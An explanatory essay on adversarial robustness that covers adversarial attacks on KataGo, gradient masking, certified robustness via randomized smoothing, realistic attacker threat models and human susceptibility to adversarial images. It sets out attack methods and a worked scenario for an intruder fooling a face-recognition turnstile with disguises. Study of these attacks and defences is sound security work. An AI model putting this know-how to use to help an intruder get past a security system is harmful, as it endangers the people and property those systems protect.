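KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, began from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type of network that KataGo and its rivals use. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players, winning two of three games against professionals.

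| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on cyclic positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
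| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New program using a transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues put the first attacker's cost at 14% of KataGo's, because they used a lower estimate of what KataGo had cost to train. The last figure is large because the transformer program was cheap to train and the researchers adapted an existing attacker. The adaptation alone cost less than training the target.)

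All the attackers in the table used some form of the cyclic attack. To a person the variants differ only slightly and are equally easy to stop, but training KataGo on one variant did not protect it from the next. The researchers also found a quite different weakness in the December 2023 version, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attacker that exploited this won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, and training it took 6% of the compute used to train KataGo.

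The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. In those rounds, finding each attack also took far more computing than defending against it, about 18 times as much in total. A defender who could find attacks with less computing might eventually make KataGo too computationally demanding to beat, and Tseng and colleagues recommend research on this. However, an expert player copied several of the new attacks by hand, so only whoever discovers the method needs the computing.

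*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), a later paper by other researchers, reports a network that combines both designs and reduces the cyclic attacker's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is a large improvement against an existing attack, but KataGo's first defence also did well against the attack already known at the time. The paper leaves the design of other attacks to future work, so 23.91% is a lower bound on how often the strongest attack could succeed.

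### From Go to perception

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it ought to be an easy place to build a robust system. The best programs are much further ahead of people than any image classifier. An attacker can make only a few hundred moves at each turn, but can alter a photograph in an astronomical number of ways. Go programs also train entirely against an opponent that is trying to beat them. If such a program still has weaknesses that are easy to exploit, we should not assume that a classifier is robust because it made 30 fewer errors than a person on 12,630 road signs.

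The inference is weaker if Go programs fail for a reason that classifiers don't share. The transformer experiment suggests that the type of network is not the cause, which leaves self-play as a likely one. A program that only plays itself may never see the positions it misjudges. Image classifiers learn from photographs that people have labelled, so they wouldn't have this particular weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

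People can also see every stone in a cyclic attack, and a beginner can learn to recognize the danger, whereas the usual attack on a classifier is invisible to them. The rules of Go settle who won, but people can disagree about what a photograph shows. Go is therefore good evidence that a system can be much better than people on average and still have weaknesses that are easy to exploit, but its win rates can't be used to estimate how often an attack on a camera would work.

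The Go researchers call a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which an ordinary competent person could take over and consistently do much better. A system can meet this standard despite making mistakes that people would make too, which answers the complaint that worst-case assessment fails every classifier and every person. KataGo does not meet it, because an amateur can stop a cyclic attack virtually every time by capturing the small group inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues think that classifiers which fail on tiny changes to photographs probably don't meet it either, though that depends on how well people resist such changes.

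Their second measure is the least computing power an attacker needs to train a program that reliably beats the system. It puts worst-case performance on a scale, so a regulator could ask for a system that would cost an attacker more to break than the attacker would gain. Any measured figure is an upper limit, because somebody may find an attack that needs less computing power.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

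Testing a defence only against an existing attacker can be misleading, as KataGo's first defence shows. By May 2023, the original cyclic attacker had lost all 50 of its games against the retrained KataGo at 32 visits. After further training against the new version, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than at 32.

How hard it is to defend a system depends on whether the defender or the attacker moves first. In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow observed that a defender who has seen the attack can train on it and usually wins, but that defence becomes extremely difficult if the defender has to commit first and the attacker can respond. A company that sells a product has committed first. An evaluator therefore has to study how a defence works and design an attack for it, which is called adaptive evaluation. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack can't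 replace this, because it isn't designed for any particular new defence.

Gradient masking, as Goodfellow calls it, can also mislead people evaluating image classifiers. If a designer rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and a standard white-box attack has nothing to follow. But the network still makes the same mistakes on the rounded pictures. An attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent, or build the picture on a substitute model and then use it against the original. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so if a black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails, the evaluator should suspect masking.

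Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found in 2018 that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year relied on some form of masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences. Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr's team got past all thirteen defences by working out what each one depended on and attacking that.

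*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes the result as a cycle in which each defence counters particular attacks and the next attack gets around it. In the paper's words, the attacker "only needs to find an undefended vector". A defender can't show by testing alone that no undefended vectors remain.

### What a certificate proves

Some researchers have tried to end the cycle with proofs. A certificate for an image is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit will alter the classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing is one of the few certification methods that work for large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result for it in 2019.

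A program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every pixel in each, runs the classifier on them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose σ is 0.5, half the full brightness range, which looks like heavy static, and 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph are classified as "dog".

Now an attacker changes the photograph. The size of the change, d, is the straight-line distance between the old and new pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the brightness values. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and the change moves the whole cloud by d. When d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of "dog" answers can't fall very far.

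To find out how far, imagine the set of all pictures that the network calls "dog". Nobody knows its shape, only that it contains 90% of the original cloud. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the worst possible shape. It is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, so that the cloud moves straight towards the edge. The problem then has only one dimension. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. If p₁ is the original share of the top answer and p₂ that of the runner-up, then after a change of size d

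share of the top answer ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ)

share of the runner-up ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ)

The answer is safe as long as the first number is larger than the second. They become equal at

d = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. No attack smaller than that can change the answer, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The proof doesn't depend on the network's inner workings, so it applies to very large networks.

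The program has to estimate the shares from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The sample also limits the radius. Even if the program labeled 100,000 out of 100,000 noisy copies "dog", it could guarantee a radius of only about 1.9 at this noise level, with 99.9% confidence. More noise would allow a larger radius but would also hide more of the dog.

A radius of 0.64 is small. Changing each of the 150,528 brightness values in a 224 by 224 colour image by just 1/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.5. Laboratory tests commonly allow changes of up to 4/255 per value, which can add up to a distance of about 6.1. The guarantee doesn't even cover turning one pixel from black to white, a distance of about 1.7, though that change would rarely fool the classifier in practice.

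Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier both gets right and can certify to a given radius. It is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack of that size, whereas robust accuracy measured with a real attack is an upper bound. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised that to 71% in 2022 by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. The other 29% of images were still misclassified or uncertified, at a radius that allows an average change of only a third of a brightness step per color value.

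Certificates do not prevent the repetition attack either. An attacker who can choose his starting picture will look for one that the classifier gets wrong or can't certify. If certified accuracy is 71% and he draws nine pictures at random, he has a 95% chance of getting at least one such picture, although he may still have to find a change that makes the classifier get it wrong.

The main objection to certificates is that they cover only specified kinds of change. Goodfellow gave the example of a handwriting classifier that withstood months of public attacks that limited the change to any one pixel. It failed when attackers instead limited the total change across all pixels, which let them alter a few pixels heavily. That classifier had no certificate, but he pointed out that every certificate then available was also tied to one measure of distance. Putting a sticker on a sign or photographing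 an apple through a mesh bag doesn't keep the change within any such limit.

Despite this objection, guarantees are useful because a certificate permanently rules out the attacks it covers, whereas a defence that has only survived testing may fail against a later attack. Certificates are most useful where something outside the classifier restricts what an attacker can change. Researchers can also prove guarantees for other changes, such as a sticker of limited size. But they have to specify each kind of change in advance, and nobody had thought to protect KataGo against giving away two stones.

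## Judging by what real attackers do

On the realistic-attacker view, an assessor should start with the people who might want a system to fail, and ask what they would gain, what they can get access to, how much money and effort an attack would take, and whether an easier method would work as well. People who hold this view accept that a skilled attacker can find errors in KataGo or in an image classifier, but they doubt that a hospital or carmaker should pay to remove those errors before it has dealt with the attacks that criminals and vandals already use.

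Raff, Benaroch and Farris report in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one, and that the result usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. An operator that faces few attacks of this kind would spend much more computing on training and get a less accurate system.

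### What an attacker has to get right

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what limits their choice of input.

| Limit on the attacker | What he may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, changed so slightly that no person could tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
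| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a real input | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing case of a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with an indistinguishable change. A less noticeable change may be easier to deny or may work for longer, but an attacker who can't manage one can make a bigger change. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping or a recording of somebody's television. Yet well over fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives a random picture and may change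 it only slightly. Those papers mentioned real situations only occasionally and almost never discussed them at length.

The most common example was a stop sign with small alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, because it removes the sign from view. Signs also blow over in the wind, so carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

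This is a good reason to give doctored signs a low priority, but it doesn't settle how automated cars compare with human drivers. A missing sign endangers human drivers too, whereas an altered sign that people still read correctly misleads only the automated cars. If vandals started altering signs, the extra crashes would count only against the automated cars.

Other popular examples leave out the people who check a system's output. A driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera fines could design a number plate that the software misreads, but a misreading may send the photograph to a human reviewer. The driver would do better with a spray meant to overexpose any picture of the plate.

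Defences against tiny changes may also fail against cruder ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwriting classifier that had withstood months of public attacks that kept the change to each pixel within a set limit. They changed only the background, leaving each digit and the pixels close to it alone. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero, though a person could still read the digits. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle. This took a median of six tries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the model.

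### Why researchers test tiny changes

Researchers have tested little besides tiny changes, even though few real attacks depend on them. Goodfellow, who helped to establish the test, says this is because an altered picture close to a labelled one can be given the same label, so a computer can score any number of attacks without human help.

The perturbation budget is how much testers can change an image and still trust its original label. They should make it as large as they can without changing what the picture shows. Goodfellow says it is a common misconception that the changes are meant to be invisible. He would test on every possible image if he could label them all.

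How far a label can be trusted depends on how testers measure distance. Goodfellow's example uses handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a 4 leaves it recognisable as a 4, but moves it a straight-line distance of 4.8. In the same collection, there is a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart. A straight-line budget large enough for the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn some 4s into 9s, and the inherited label would be wrong. If testers instead measure the largest change to any one pixel, the noise comes to 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. (He left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s.)

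Goodfellow had hoped that a simple idea would win this toy game and also work on pictures that nobody could label cheaply. But by 2018, the best results came from training models directly on the game's measure of success, and those models' robustness did not extend beyond it. He still valued the game for basic research because it is clearly defined and very hard to win.

### Evidence from working systems

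In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied how attackers target systems that companies run. The project followed a seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident they could trace to laboratory-style adversarial examples or computed gradients.

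They then obtained data from a security company that uses a neural network to detect phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the network gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques known for decades.

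This sample could easily miss a sophisticated attack. If a phisher completely fooled the network, it would classify his page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would never reach the experts. The data show that simple methods still work, but they don't rule out the use of advanced ones. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" in the slides for their conference talk, where they ask whether real attackers compute gradients.

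Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers, each combining learned models with other methods. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, such as someone sending large numbers of trial messages. Deep neural networks are most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past every layer, and the system doesn't return its decision immediately.

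Blocking bulk submissions makes searching for mistakes much slower. An attacker needs about 300 random tries to find a mistake in a classifier with a 1% error rate, which takes 30 seconds at ten tries a second but about ten months if the attacker gets one answer a day.

The number of tries is still a poor measure of the time and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few tries as possible, the winning team used 320 tries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

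They recommend that researchers describe the attacker's aims and access in relation to the whole system, and include human labour in the cost. They see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. They also want companies to publish outlines of their systems and pay outsiders for finding flaws. They want researchers to release their code, which only half of the papers did.

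Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. They found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is realistic, including more queries than an outsider could make. But they concluded that all six kinds of attack they considered, including adversarial examples, are relevant in practice, and that some need few enough queries to be feasible.

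More recently, Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on learned systems. Three were academic demonstrations that left out the system around the model. In most of the others, they judged that ordinary security measures were enough or would have greatly reduced the risk. The clearest exception was an antivirus program that anyone could buy and take apart, where they considered a more robust model one of the few workable remedies. These are expert judgements about a small set of cases, and nobody tested the suggested measures. Raff and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attackers with partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, while those with full knowledge always succeeded. A 33% success rate would still be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

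*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about systems that detect intruders on computer networks. It argues that outsiders normally can't query these systems, let alone see their gradients, and that simple blind changes to network traffic are more practical. The paper cites earlier work by Apruzzese for the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, and it reports no new search for such cases.

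An attacker without gradients can still run much the same attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file, keeps the most successful and repeats the process. Gradients mainly help in choosing which changes to try, so an attacker without them has to try more.

### Why past attacks may be a poor guide

A record with few sophisticated attacks is weak evidence about future ones. The same is true of Waymo's mileage and of KataGo's years of use before the cyclic attack. Attackers have more to gain as more doors, payments and vehicles depend on a system, and attacks become easier once somebody publishes a method. A phisher who would never compute a gradient may use a program that does it. Some successful attacks also leave no record, because the victim never learns that the system made a mistake.

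Raff and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They advise companies to plan for that, and consider the risk especially high for governments, banks and firms that supply models to others. The record of past attacks is most informative for spam and phishing, where attackers have been active for decades, and much less informative for a new kind of system that nobody has yet had a reason to attack.

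There are also reasons to study the toy game even if no real attacker ever plays it. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that the game remains largely unsolved after a decade of research, although its rules are clear. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots, an attacker may write anything, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. The best attacks often come from human experts because automatic searches work poorly. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make progress on the well-defined problem, they have little hope of solving the vaguer one. They acknowledge a more optimistic reading, that the new problems look harder because researchers are finally working on real security.

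An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content can make tiny changes, so a classifier must resist those to resist him. But resisting them isn't enough, as the background attack on the handwriting classifier showed. An assessor therefore learns more when a classifier fails in the toy game than when it succeeds. This reasoning applies only to the classifier, though. A building with a vulnerable camera can still be secure if a guard stops the people the camera wrongly admits.

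*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a scientific reason for testing programs even if no one attacks them. An attacker can often reduce a program's accuracy to that of random guessing, far below that of the least informed person, even when the program is normally more accurate than people. The paper takes this as a sign that people and programs make decisions in fundamentally different ways.

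### A threat model for a face-recognition entrance

Suppose an office building has a camera that opens a turnstile for any of 500 employees. A guard watches the lobby by day but not at night, and the manufacturer sells the same system to anyone. An intruder wants to get in once and steal some laptops.

| | Day, with a guard | Night, without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To pass as any one of the 500 employees | The same |
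| Knowledge | Employees' faces from public photographs, and the behaviour of a copy he has bought | The same |
| What he can show the camera | A face that looks real and uncovered | Anything, including a mask, a photograph or patterned glasses |
| Tries at the door | One or two before the guard steps in | As many as the system allows |
| Easier ways in | Following an employee through the turnstile | Forcing another door |
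| Defences outside the classifier | Showing the guard the photograph of the matched employee | Depth and heat sensors, a card as well as a face, a limit on tries |

The intruder doesn't care which employee he passes as, so the number of employees matters. Suppose the system wrongly matches a stranger to a given employee once in 100,000 comparisons, independently for each employee. The chance that it mistakes him for at least one of the 500 is

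1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

With 5,000 employees it would be about 4.9%. At 0.5%, a gang would need about 600 members for a 95% chance that the turnstile would open for at least one of them without a disguise. One person trying repeatedly would gain little, because the system would usually produce the same result for the same face.

The intruder gains much more by buying a copy of the system, loading it with employees' photographs, and testing disguises on it. These tests are imperfect because he doesn't have the photographs the building uses or the lighting in its lobby.

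According to Gilmer and colleagues, during the day an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the camera to glasses that fool only the camera. If the guard can see the photograph of the matched employee, the glasses won't work unless the intruder happens to look like that employee. At night, the glasses might be enough.

An evaluator using this threat model would test masks, photographs and glasses on a real camera, allow few attempts at the door but plenty of practice beforehand, and report how often the turnstile opened. A perturbation budget would be of little use, because the intruder can't edit the image between the camera and the software. Someone who had broken into the building's network might be able to edit the image, but could probably add his own face to the list of employees instead.

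The threat model also has to change as the product spreads. If a reliable way of making disguises costs $50,000 to develop, nobody would develop it to rob one office they could enter by following an employee. If 1,000 buildings use the same system, the development cost falls to $50 per building, and each owner faces a greater risk without having changed anything.

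## Judging by human perception, and whether people are fooled too

Patterned glasses can make a face-recognition camera mistake an intruder for an employee, but a guard who can compare the intruder's face with the employee's photograph will stop most people whose glasses fool only the camera. On the human-perception view, an assessor should look above all for mistakes that no competent person would make, like the camera's. The assessor shows people and the program the same altered pictures, and counts an error against the program only if people still see the right answer.

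People who hold this view point out that many safeguards depend on somebody noticing a problem. A driver can slow down when fog hides the signs, but nobody can respond to a change too small to see. They also argue that if an attack alters a picture of a horse so much that nobody would call it a horse, it makes little sense to count it as an error when the program doesn't either.

### Correct answers and human answers

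Goodfellow judges a program by whether its answer is correct, even if people would answer differently. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, gives one reason. If an adversarial example were defined as an input on which a program disagrees with people, no adversarial example could fool people. Human judgement is also plainly the wrong standard for some tasks. Many people in a hurry would call 91 prime, though it is 7 times 13, and nobody would want a program to copy that mistake.

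Pictures are harder to judge than numbers because an altered photograph no longer records a real scene, so no fact about the world determines what it shows. Elsayed and colleagues therefore kept the label that people had given the original photograph, and made changes that they considered too small to alter the true class. This means that the correctness standard also relies on human judgement in practice. The two standards can still give different verdicts when people misread the picture. If an altered picture of a dog looks like a cat at a glance but like a dog on a longer look, a program that answers "cat" is wrong by Goodfellow's standard, but whether it is wrong by the human-perception standard depends on how long the people had to look.

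The standards also disagree about heavily altered pictures that a program still gets "right". Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack by making large, obvious changes to a picture, chosen to keep the program's answer the same. On small colour pictures in ten classes, the program stayed 100% correct and almost fully confident as the objects turned into coloured noise. A second program, not used to make the pictures, got 48.5% right. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the first program, though that is too few people to say by how much.

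A tester who keeps the original labels would score the first program as fully correct. By the standard of human perception, its certainty looks unjustified, because people can hardly make out what the pictures show. Someone who prefers to judge by the labels could reply that the pictures must still contain evidence of their class, since the second program did nearly five times as well as guessing.

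### Patterns that people do not see

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues defended a version of that reply in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the right answer but that people can't see.

To test this, they altered each training picture slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as "cat" on an ordinary picture of a dog. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10% right, the new network got about 63% right when they had chosen the wrong classes at random. In a harder version, they used the same wrong class for every picture of a given class, so everything a person could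 recognise pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got about 44% right. It can only have learned this from the alterations, so the alterations must carry information about the real classes.

This result weakens the claim that a network which fails on an invisible change has learned nothing real. It also suggests a drawback of judging programs by human perception. If a program finds more cancers than a radiologist because it uses a pattern she can't see, a hospital that made it ignore the pattern might miss the extra cancers. But a program is still wrong if it labels a picture of a dog as a cat because an attacker added a pattern that usually accompanies cats.

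In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks what these patterns are. Some may be real properties of objects that people fail to notice, and others may be artefacts of the way a network processes a picture. Buckner compares artefacts to lens flare in a photograph, which comes from light interacting with a camera that is working normally. A viewer can mistake the flare for an object in the scene, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was.

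On this analysis, relying on an unfamiliar pattern is an error when the user doesn't know what produces it or when it stops being informative. A hospital could check whether a program stays accurate on a new scanner. If it doesn't, the pattern probably came from the old scanner, not the disease.

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured how much attacks on 283 networks changed the parts of a picture that people rely on. It compared the pixels that successful attacks changed with maps in which people had marked what helped them recognise an object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. The match was worse for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.53), although fooling those networks took larger changes. For one network with 89.57% accuracy, attacks tended slightly to avoid the parts that people had marked.

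Linsley and colleagues then trained some networks to rely on the marked parts. Successful attacks on these networks had to distort a monkey's face, for example, while leaving the rest of the picture alone. The researchers argue that people would notice such an attack more easily or be fooled by it too, which would make it less useful to an attacker. They inferred this from the maps, without showing people the attacked pictures.

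### Showing adversarial images to people

Elsayed and colleagues showed attacked pictures to people. Nobody can compute gradients for a brain, so they relied on transfer, building each picture to fool ten networks at once. They also added a stage to the networks that blurs the edges of a picture as the eye does. The attack changed brightness values by 32 of the 255 steps, which people could notice on the screen. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

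Any added pattern makes a picture harder to read, so the researchers also tested the same patterns upside down. The table shows how many people did worse on the attacked pictures.

| Choice | People tested | Worse than on clean pictures | Worse than with the pattern upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

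About two-thirds of the comparisons with the upside-down pattern went the expected way. Half would have done so by chance, so the effect is real but modest. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. They might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the intended class more than half the time for all three pairs.

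The pictures generally did not fool people who had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues suggest this may be because people resist attacks better when the later stages of visual processing have time to feed back to the earlier ones, or because people are still vulnerable, but to different pictures from the ones that fool networks.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess a network's mistakes. In one of their eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". They chose between the network's label and a label from another pattern, and picked the network's 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Another 200 people saw handwritten digits that an attack had altered and had to say which wrong digit the network had mistaken each one for, and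 89% of them did better than chance. When people were asked simply to say what each abstract pattern was, choosing from all 48 labels, 90% did better than chance.

"Better than chance" is a weak test when there are 48 labels. Someone guessing at random would match the network on one pattern on average, so a person who matched it on only two of the 48 patterns would count as better than chance. About a quarter of random guessers would match it on at least two. The 90% figure therefore shows that most people had some idea of what the network had responded to, but not that they usually gave the same answer.

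Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers made a similar criticism in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us about Human Vision?* (2020), after reanalysing these data and running five experiments. They found that the agreement between people and networks was much weaker than Zhou and Firestone had suggested, and that it depended on which pictures and answers the experimenter chose. For images made with some well-known methods, there was no agreement at all. Agreement also wouldn't show that people had been fooled, because someone can see a 4 and still guess that a machine read it as a 9.

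Two later experiments found that people were affected even without split-second viewing. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran, Goodfellow and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Although often neither looked anything like a cat, people chose the version altered to make a model classify it as one slightly more often than chance. This happened even when no brightness value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

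Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found a much larger effect in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023). Small image changes designed using ordinary networks hardly affected people's answers. But when the researchers used networks made more robust by adversarial training, changes of the same size often made people report a different object, and the researchers could choose which one. This means that the stronger a classifier's defences are, the more likely a successful attack on it is to change what people see.

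### Pictures that no longer show their label

This creates a problem for measuring robust accuracy, because testers keep the original label after the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked how often the label no longer fits. They ran AutoAttack on their best CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255. The classifier got 7,371 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures right, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three of the researchers then classified the 2,629 pictures it got wrong and marked their confidence in each answer as high or low. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, was a fourth rater.

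The three people got about 64% of these pictures right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of these four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures, 28% of the classifier's apparent errors, were invalid adversarial images, meaning attacked pictures that no longer show their original class to a human viewer. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the classifier because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of another class, while the rest showed nothing clear.

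| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference in percentage points | 16.75 | 16.97 |

Removing the invalid pictures raises both scores by about six points and leaves the gap between them almost unchanged, so invalid pictures don't explain why this classifier does worse than people. They do help explain why nobody scores 100% on this test, and why classifiers' scores may level off near 90%, as the same researchers predict, however large the classifiers get.

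The human figures are estimates from a small study. The raters never saw the 7,371 pictures that the classifier got right, and the 90.46% assumes that people would get all of them right too. If people misclassified 3% of them, their average would fall to about 88%. Some of those 7,371 may also be invalid, since a classifier can give a picture its original label when people no longer would. The rise to 96.46% is partly a result of the method, because a picture counted as invalid only if most of the raters had misclassified it. The raters were three researchers from one team, who may not classify small, blurry pictures as other people would.

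The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so the attack affected people too. However, they saw the attacked versions first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The largest imbalance between the raters and the classifier is that AutoAttack searched only for changes that would fool the classifier. As Bartoldson and colleagues say, their figures don't measure how people would do if somebody attacked them directly.

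They propose that people identify the invalid pictures and remove them from the test, and that researchers design attacks that leave the original class visible. The first proposal would be laborious because people would have to recheck the pictures for every new classifier, which small perturbation budgets were meant to avoid. An attack makes a different picture for each classifier, so a photograph that becomes invalid in an attack on one may stay valid in an attack on another.

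### Do true adversarial examples for people exist?

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, call it a myth that people suffer from adversarial vulnerability. They say nobody has found an adversarial example for people in the strict machine-learning sense, where an attacker can take any picture and get it classified as any other class they choose by making a tiny change. For example, a standard network classifies a picture of bananas as a crocodile after each pixel value is changed by at most 1% of the brightness range. Wichmann and Geirhos predict that no change of that size could do the same to a person, and call this the crocodile conjecture.

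They exclude visual illusions and pictures that are already hard or ambiguous, because each depends on a particular image. They also describe a test that could prove them wrong, in which people choose between "banana" and "crocodile" while looking directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with the change still limited to 1%.

| Experiment | Largest change per brightness value | Effect on people | Why it doesn't refute the conjecture |
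|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 12.5% | More mistakes between two related classes | Large changes, very short viewing, and pictures that extended beyond central vision |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Under 1% at the smallest | A slight preference for the intended version | People compared two pictures and did not misclassify either |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Limited in total, not per value | People often reported the intended class | A few pixels may change by much more than 1% |
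| Bartoldson and colleagues | About 3% | Some confident mistakes | Works on only some pictures, and the attacker didn't choose the new class |

None of these experiments meets the test, so the conjecture still stands, but it is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. Gaziv's team got people to report classes chosen in advance, using changes that researchers had expected people to ignore. The deceptive pictures in the CIFAR-10 study led people to the same wrong answers as the classifier. People are far harder to fool than ordinary networks, but small, deliberate changes can sometimes fool them.

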